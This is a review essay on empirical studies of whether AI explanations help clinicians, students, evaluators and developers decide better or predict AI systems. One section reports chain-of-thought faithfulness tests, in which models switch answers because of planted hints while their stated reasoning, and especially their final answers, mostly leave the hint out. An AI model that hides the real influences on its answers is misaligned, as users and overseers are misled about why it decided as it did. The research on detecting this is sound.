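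The opposing explanations may have worked partly by making people pause. In another experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer, with no explanation, and this also reduced overreliance. For people with low trust, the content of the supporting explanation probably mattered, because showing them a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

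The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but they compared them at moments when trust was low or high. The explanations could change how often those moments occurred and for whom, so the people compared were no longer a strictly random split. Each group also had only 20 to 30 people, so a few participants with persistently low trust could supply many of the cases.

An ordinary chatbot would also need a way to measure its user's trust. Participants reported their trust after every case, which few people would put up with in daily use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from records such as how often the AI had recently been right, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with the reported ratings (0.51), and none of their methods reliably identified when trust was low or high. High trust can also be justified, and if the AI is much more accurate than the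 user, arguments against its answers could lead the user to reject good advice.

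## Studies of clinicians and other professionals

Explanations should help trained professionals more than crowd workers, because professionals' knowledge makes them more likely to notice when an explanation is faulty. A radiologist who sees that an AI based its pneumonia diagnosis on a patch over the shoulder has good reason to overrule it. Most tests of this idea have asked clinicians to judge written cases or medical images.

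### Heat maps from a biased model

The best-known test is a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, to measure how well the clinicians did alone. Six came with a model's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians also saw explanations of these predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-rays.

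In three of the six cases, the researchers used a model with a deliberate bias. One version gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heat maps for biased predictions highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease, much as LIME had highlighted the snow behind the wolves.

The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

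| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians may have noticed the odd highlights without knowing how to interpret them, although Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* describes the result as a failure to spot the bias. A heat map shows which areas influenced the prediction but not what the model inferred from them. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which is very little evidence from which to learn that a model makes mistakes with old patients.

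### Explanations that helped

Explanations helped radiologists in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed at least one lung lesion. Radiologists who saw only the AI's output had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, which is the average of the share of diseased images and the share of healthy images they classified correctly. Those who also saw explanations scored 83.8% (p = 0.01).

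Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain in balanced accuracy came entirely from the healthy ones. This implies that the share of healthy X-rays wrongly flagged as diseased fell from about 32% to 23%. The result fits Fok and Weld's theory. If an explanation points to a suspected lesion, a radiologist can check that spot. In a patient with respiratory failure, the harder task is to determine which disease caused a visible shadow, and highlighting the shadow does not show its cause.

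*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two types of explanation by giving 220 physicians chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some of the advice came with a local explanation, which marked the relevant area of the patient's X-ray, and some with a global explanation, which showed a typical image of the suggested disease for comparison.

| Format | Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | When it was wrong |
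|---|---|---|
| Local | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Local explanations gave better results than the other format unless the AI was wrong most of the time. Physicians accepted or rejected the advice faster with local explanations, but they also trusted these explanations more whether or not the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, most physicians followed it in both formats. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the study cannot show whether either format is better than advice alone.

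An explanation's format also affects which errors people can find. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* observed radiologists using an AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One format let them verify individual lesions but not check how the system got from the lesions to a stage. The format they trusted most resembled clinical reasoning, and that resemblance has more to do with plausibility than with accuracy.

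Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats of written explanation in an experiment with radiologists. Diagnoses were about seven percentage points more accurate when radiologists saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only the language model's diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning also did better than a text comparing several possible diagnoses. This counts somewhat against the idea that rationales help mainly by covering the rival answers, although radiologists' images are very different material from law students' questions.

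### More confidence, but not always more accuracy

Many clinicians say they want explanations, and explanations often make them feel better about using AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), Chanda and colleagues built a system that gives the kind of reasons a dermatologist would. It diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, when it detects at least two known characteristics of the disease. It then names these characteristics and outlines them on the image.

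In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with both its diagnoses and explanations. Their balanced accuracy rose from about 66% to 72% with the diagnoses, but only to about 73% with the explanations added, which was not a significant gain. With the explanations, their confidence in their own decisions rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so growing familiarity with the task may account for part of those increases.

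When clinicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI only slightly more if its reasons matched their own (the correlation between trust and shared reasons was 0.087).

A later study using the same approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a benefit. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI, or roughly half an image per dermatologist. Results for other specialists are similar. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Only eight of the studies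 in the review (15.7%) were rated as having a low risk of bias.

Higher confidence helps only if it rises more for right decisions than for wrong ones. An experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found some evidence of this pattern among 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making* (2026) reports that their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% with a language model's explanation added. The difference was not significant, but with the explanation, the physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right. Doctors who can tell when they might be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure.

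The physicians also resisted wrong advice better than the lay participants did, so expertise offered some protection in this study, though it offered little in Jabbour's. One possible reason is that the physicians could compare a written explanation with the photograph, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's study had to guess what a highlighted area meant.

### Medical students and persuasive rationales

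Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, ran a preregistered experiment with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 cases, each with five possible drugs, one of which was right. Before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, and they earned more for better estimates. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank. The students had scored 61.7% on similar questions on their own.

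The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups. Half saw a single recommendation, and half saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each. Some students in each half also saw a written rationale. Accuracy here means the final probability students gave to the right drug.

| | No rationale | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Rationales raised students' scores by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the net effect was a gain of 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same, rationales would raise average scores with any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time. Even with rationales, students averaged about 71%, slightly less than they would have scored by putting all their points on the AI's recommendation every time.

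The harm was mainly to students who had started out right. When the AI contradicted them with a wrong answer, they assigned the right drug an average of 35.7% without a rationale and 21.3% with one. When the AI was right, a rationale helped students who had started out wrong, raising their average for the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%.

Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a model of how people update their beliefs. Suppose a student gives the recommended drug a probability of $p$ before the advice, the AI is right with probability $\mu$, and there are $n$ drugs. The student's belief afterwards is

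$$\frac{p\,\mu\,\psi}{p\,\mu\,\psi + (1-p)\,\frac{1-\mu}{n-1}}$$

where $\psi$ is the extra weight that a persuasive rationale adds. With no rationale, $\psi = 1$ and the formula is Bayes' rule. A student who gave the drug 30% should move to about 82%. If a rationale doubles the weight ($\psi = 2$), she moves to about 90%, and she does so whether the AI is right or wrong.

In the model, rationales for wrong answers are on average as convincing as those for right ones. This assumption is probably too strong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, some rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and in Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments, coherent reasoning was a sign of a correct answer. But the model can still hold approximately if readers don't notice such signs.

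Khanna and colleagues expected that showing probabilities would protect students, but concluded that it made rationales more harmful. When the AI was wrong, rationales lowered scores by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Both figures are uncertain enough that the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities also scored higher on the AI's errors than those who did not, both without rationales (18.2% against 10.4%) and with them (11.6% against 7.3%).

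The researchers' main practical proposal is that an AI should explain itself only when its confidence is high. They estimate that this would bring a net gain of 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 points for explaining everything. Their own figures do not support the rule well, though withholding persuasive text from doubtful answers is sensible. The AI was right on 74.4% of the cases above their cut-off, hardly more than its 73.4% overall, so its confidence was a poor guide to when to explain. The rule would also cover only 52% of cases. The 4.4 points appear to be the average gain in those cases, which would make the gain across all cases about 2.3 points, less than from explaining everything. Their proposal to give rationales only to less able students has the same problem, since it covers half the students. The estimates of economic value also contain an error. A 3.3-point gain on 500 million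 diagnoses, at $11,000 per error, comes to about $180 billion, not the $1.82 billion they report.

No participant used a system that explained only some of its answers. Users might learn that a missing explanation means the system is unsure, which could help them more than the calculation suggests. A more reliable measure of confidence would also improve the rule.

### Doctors and cited sources

Citations give doctors something to check besides the rationale. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw the answer from CORA, which retrieves passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports before a language model writes an answer. The physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

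Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used CORA. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA alone was probably still more accurate than the physicians who used it. It was right 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions that three physicians each rated.

What physicians did when CORA contradicted them depended heavily on how they read the citations.

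| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Checking the citations was a reasonable strategy, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters thought a citation supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But the check failed when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. In those cases, most physicians gave up a correct answer.

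These figures do not show that citations caused the mistakes. Every physician saw citations, so there was no comparison group that saw only CORA's answers, and a physician whom the answer had already convinced may have been readier to see support in the passages. The comparison on CORA's errors also rests on only 48 decisions. Still, these physicians were misled despite their expertise and despite reading the evidence, whereas most of the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link.

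### Screening proposals for innovation

Professionals outside medicine often make judgments that have no agreed right answer. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals submitted to a challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises. They made 3,002 decisions in total. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Evaluators worked alone, with an AI's recommendations, or with recommendations and a written rationale.

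Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased this compliance further but did not improve decisions. Evaluators complied more when the rationales were more persuasive and more consistent across the judging criteria.

The 2025 paper found that AI recommendations, with or without rationales, beat unaided screening. But a newer version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that recommendations improved decisions only when given without rationales. It attributes this to rejections of proposals that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. Evaluators who might have overruled a mistaken rejection apparently read the rationale instead of checking the proposal themselves.

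The experiment shows that rationales changed professionals' decisions on real submissions without making them agree more with the experts. It does not show that the evaluators rejected the best proposals. An expert panel's view is a weaker standard than a biopsy result, because the panel may also overlook an unusual idea that would have succeeded. Rejected proposals are rarely reconsidered, so there is little chance to discover a mistaken rejection.

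### From test cases to live care

The people who screened proposals were doing something close to their normal work, unlike the clinicians in the medical studies. Clinicians reading a vignette get all the information at once and can't examine the patient, order another scan or wait a day to see whether a treatment works. This could make AI errors look more dangerous than they are, since in practice a later test might catch a wrong diagnosis. But it could also make them look less dangerous, since a busy doctor may check an explanation less carefully than a volunteer who knows that someone is studying her decisions.

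The AI's error rate in these studies is as artificial as in the online experiments. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit from explanations but included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so agreeing with the AI more often would have raised accuracy. Jabbour's study had the opposite imbalance, because the biased model gave the advice in half of the AI-supported cases.

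Explanations can also take up doctors' time, which accuracy scores don't measure. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examined how explanations affect ophthalmologists' diagnostic accuracy, efficiency and workflow. If an explanation adds 30 seconds to each case, a doctor who sees 40 patients a day loses 20 minutes that she could have spent on the few difficult cases. Explanations need not slow doctors down, since the physicians in Prinster and colleagues' study decided faster with local explanations than with global ones.

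No published trial in routine care seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to the same AI with and without explanations. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* came closer to practice than most research by testing an AI on patients at several German hospitals, where the AI had higher balanced accuracy than the dermatologists. But it compared the AI's diagnoses with the doctors' and did not test explanations or changes in treatment decisions. A trial that tested these would have to follow patients long enough to learn which diagnoses were right. It would also need a very large number of patients, because explanations do harm mainly when the model is wrong, and a good model makes few errors.

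## Tests of whether explanations let people predict the system

When explanations fail to improve decisions, accuracy scores don't show why. People may have misunderstood how the system works, or they may have understood it well but still couldn't tell its good outputs from its bad ones. A simulatability test checks understanding by asking people to predict the system's output, whether or not that output is correct.

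### How the test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of the test with undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students had to predict the outputs of neural networks. One network judged whether a film review was positive, and another judged from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first version, called forward simulation, each student went through four steps:

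1. Study 16 examples, each with the right answer and the model's output.
2. Predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the model's output on the inputs from step 2 again.

The estimated benefit of the explanations is the gain in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. In the other version, counterfactual simulation, students saw an input, the model's output and an altered copy of the input. They predicted the output for the altered copy, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

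Hase and Bansal fixed some flaws in earlier tests. They never explained the inputs for which students had to predict the model's output, because an explanation can reveal that output (LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability). They also balanced the data so that students could not succeed by working out the right answers themselves.

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights for the most important features, and Anchor gives a short rule that almost guarantees the output. The prototype method shows the known case that the model treats as most similar. The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The composite combines all four. The table shows the change in people's prediction accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns combine answers from both versions of the test, and the last two separate the same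 answers by version.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. The study was also small, with 39 completed tests and margins of error of around 8 to 13 points, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

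The study compared each student's answers with their own earlier ones. By step 4, students had studied the examples twice and were answering the same questions a second time, so practice may account for some of the gains. A separate group repeating the test without explanations would have shown whether it did.

One test item suggests why explanations often failed. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the model rated it negative. Students who had seen an explanation got only 7 of 13 predictions right. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made the output positive, so it didn't apply to a review without that word. LIME gave tiny weights to the words that changed, so students had no reason to expect that changing them would matter.

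### Predicting a language model from its rationale

A rationale can state a general principle, which should make it easier to apply to new questions than a list of word weights. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether language models' answers follow the principles in their rationales. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers generated related questions like this one, asked crowd workers what the rationale implied about the model's answer to each, and then put the questions to the model. They called the result precision:

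$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inferences that match the model's actual answer}}{\text{questions where the reader could infer an answer}}$$

On yes/no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for coin flips. For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there. Whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after its answer made no clear difference.

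These figures can't show how much the rationales helped, because the researchers did not measure how well people predict the answers without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added that comparison. Its 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation and then after seeing it.

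| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth present it as evidence that explanations help. The rise in confidence was much larger. According to the volunteers' notes, some found a criterion in the explanation, such as who qualifies for free school lunches, and applied it correctly to the new question. Others gave up a correct prediction because of a detail that did not matter. One person read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

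Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to language models, which benefited far more than people did. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to predict, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the AI's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Researchers increasingly use AI readers because they are cheap, but this result suggests that an explanation can help an AI reader without helping a person.

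That matters for interpreting Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who report the most favourable results for recent models. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. A pair might be two patients whose records differ in one or two details. Five other language models predicted the second answer from the first, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

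$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, which corresponds to increases of about 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The predictors still got roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. As the researchers emphasise, a model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information an outsider lacks. But most of the benefit came from having any sensible argument for the answer.

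In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 was asked to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men, or making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to let the car drive on, and its explanation gave the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

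### Whether the stated reasoning mentions what changed the answer

The car example is also a small test of faithfulness, because the researchers changed one detail and the answer changed in a way the stated principle could not explain. Most faithfulness tests of language models similarly change the question by adding a hint.

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask it again, adding a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and the model now answers B. They then read its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. They count the reasoning as faithful if it mentions the professor, and unfaithful if it argues for B without doing so. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning mentions the hint.

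Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to show that such hints shifted models' answers, while the models' reasoning left the hints out. In 2025 Anthropic applied it to reasoning models, which companies train to write long chains of thought. Young reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

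These rates are specific to the models and conditions tested. Young gave 498 questions to 12 models with publicly available weights, using six kinds of hint that all pointed to wrong answers. The faithfulness rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. When the hint was that a professor favoured an answer, models mentioned it 53.9% of the time, compared with 79.4% when the hint was that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

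DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. Young's overall rate was 69.7% when one language model judged the reasoning and 82.6% when a combination of keyword search and three other models did. A difference of 10 or 20 points between models in separate studies is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

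Models disclosed much less in the final answer, which is written for the user, than in the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A user who reads only the answer and its rationale would usually not learn that a hint had changed the answer.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested some newer models in December 2025. When a question contained a hint, GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 2.0% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. Mehta counted every question with a hint, including those where the model ignored it and had little reason to mention it, so these are not faithfulness rates in the usual sense. When Mehta instructed models to look for hints and report them, they reported every hint, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions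 that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points.

The problem persists in later models. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) altered the scenarios in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models made decisions. When a model had justified its decision by expected value (weighing likely gains and losses), the alteration changed the decision in the predicted direction between 59% and 88% of the time. The stated reasons were therefore somewhat connected to the decisions, but the explanations left out some factors that substantially changed decisions.

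*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers inserted a thought into a model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the thought's influence in 35.3% of cases when the thought was plausible and in 5.1% when it was extreme.

### What a missing hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They had three small models answer each question many times. One model's chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts, which suggests that single answers often omit it by chance. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of mentioning hints hidden in formatting or data tags.

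They also took reasoning that failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, so the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. Their distinction is sound, and researchers should not treat hint tests as the only measure of faithfulness. But it makes little difference to a user who gets one explanation, because if the omitted factor changed the answer, the user will misjudge the answer either way.

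Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because the hints mislead fewer of them. Mayne and colleagues give this as a reason to test prediction instead. They note that Anthropic wrote in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning. Hint-test results may not carry over to ordinary questions either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

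### Ratings, scores and people's performance

Researchers can score an explanation without measuring anyone's decisions. They can test its faithfulness, ask readers how plausible or satisfying it is, or check whether it helps people predict the system. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities and argues that no single measure is enough.

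Readers' ratings of explanations are the easiest measure to collect, but they seem to be a poor guide to the other measures. Students in Hase and Bansal's study rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in their prediction accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points. This doesn't rule out a useful relationship, but it gives no good evidence of one. Students also rated the composite explanations among the best, though these did not clearly help them predict the system.

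Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.012) between how plausible a rationale seemed and how accurately it let readers infer the model's other answers. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noisy ratings can't explain the result. Training a model to write explanations people like may therefore make its explanations more convincing without making them describe the model any better.

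Prediction tests are more demanding than ratings, but researchers still have to measure decisions to judge whether an explanation improves them. The New York apartment experiments and the study of German estate agents showed that people can get better at predicting a model without making better decisions, or make better decisions without getting better at predicting it.

### Correct advice with an incorrect explanation

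An explanation can also do harm when the AI's advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Participants either worked without AI or received an AI's advice alone, with correct explanations, or with incorrect ones. They then did the task without help.

Incorrect explanations of correct advice made people and AI less accurate together. They also made people worse at the task once the AI was gone, because people had learned to look for the wrong features. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. An experiment that recorded only whether people followed correct advice could miss this harm, which matters most where people use AI to learn or where an employer expects them to catch the AI's mistakes later. The task was identifying architectural styles, which most people know little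 about, so experts would probably be harder to mislead.

### Whether more faithful explanations would help

The explanations in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment were incorrect because they contained false statements about buildings. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the AI's output. If an AI had identified a building's style by an irrelevant feature, a faithful explanation would have named that feature, and a beginner might have learned it as a rule. An unfaithful explanation copied from a good textbook would have taught the beginner something true. People therefore need correct explanations to learn a task and faithful ones to know when to distrust the system.

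*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanation methods, starts from the idea that a fully faithful and complete explanation would by definition allow accurate prediction of a model's behaviour. But this holds only if the reader can use the explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful, yet a person can learn almost nothing from them.

Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity and asked whether a given change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was with the conversation alone. One tool's output usually mentioned both the relevant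 feature and the behaviour, but it said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. The tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a particular quirk, so they may be better suited to finding planted quirks than to everyday prediction.

More faithful explanations should help most when they reveal a reason that the reader can recognise as bad. If an explanation showed that a model chose answer B because a professor reportedly favoured it, the user would know to check the answer independently. A faithful explanation that gave a sensible reason, such as a loan applicant's debt, would help less.

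## Studies of developers looking for faults

Developers who look for faults before release have several advantages over the people who later use the system. The loan officer has to judge one label at a time, usually with no way to check it. The classifier's developers want to know whether it makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. They can run it on thousands of past applications with known outcomes, change a detail in an application and run it again, and retrain the classifier if they find a problem. Developers may need to see a fault only once, so an explanation that exposes it in one case out of 50 could help them, even though it would rarely help the officer.

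### Data scientists and six planted problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had first interviewed six data scientists about problems they often face, and built those problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a developer might do to fill in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

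Five participants saw SHAP charts. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can inspect the whole model. The researchers asked questions about each problem in turn, such as how age was related to income, and gave participants credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
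| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 used for a present-day model | 10 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants did well on the last two problems, but neither required them to spot a fault in a chart. On the other four, they succeeded 11 times out of 44, even though the questions pointed them to the right feature. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants' average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular.

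Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They randomly showed each person either the real charts or charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable but rated it just as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model. Depending on the chart, only 1.9% to 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis measured, and about half did not understand the axis at all.

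Some people did use the charts well, including one who asked what was going on with the 37- and 38-year-olds. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People also read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. Data scientists often missed faults when they had these tools, but neither study had a group without charts, so the results don't show whether they would have missed more without them.

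Better teaching might help. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners successfully used a different explanation tool to answer questions about a model. The paper stresses that even experienced people need well-designed tutorials. But Kaur and colleagues' participants also had tutorials, so a short written introduction is apparently not enough.

### Checking whether a saliency map depends on the model

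Even someone who reads a saliency map correctly will learn nothing about a model if the map does not depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test:

1. Make a saliency map for an image with a trained network.
2. Replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards.
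3. Make the map again after each replacement and compare it with the original.

A gradient map, which shows how strongly a model's output responds to a small change in each input, should change when the model's weights change. For example, in a very small model with output $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the map consists of the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$.

Plain gradient maps and a method called GradCAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, another popular method, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any trained model. The integrated gradients method gave a mixed result. Its map's division into evidence for and against the answer broke down almost immediately, but the outline of the bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several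 layers. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have thought it still explained the network's answer.

The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of these checks depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. A method that fails on one task may therefore work on another, so developers would do best to run the check on their own model and data. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong things.

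### Faults that people do and don't suspect

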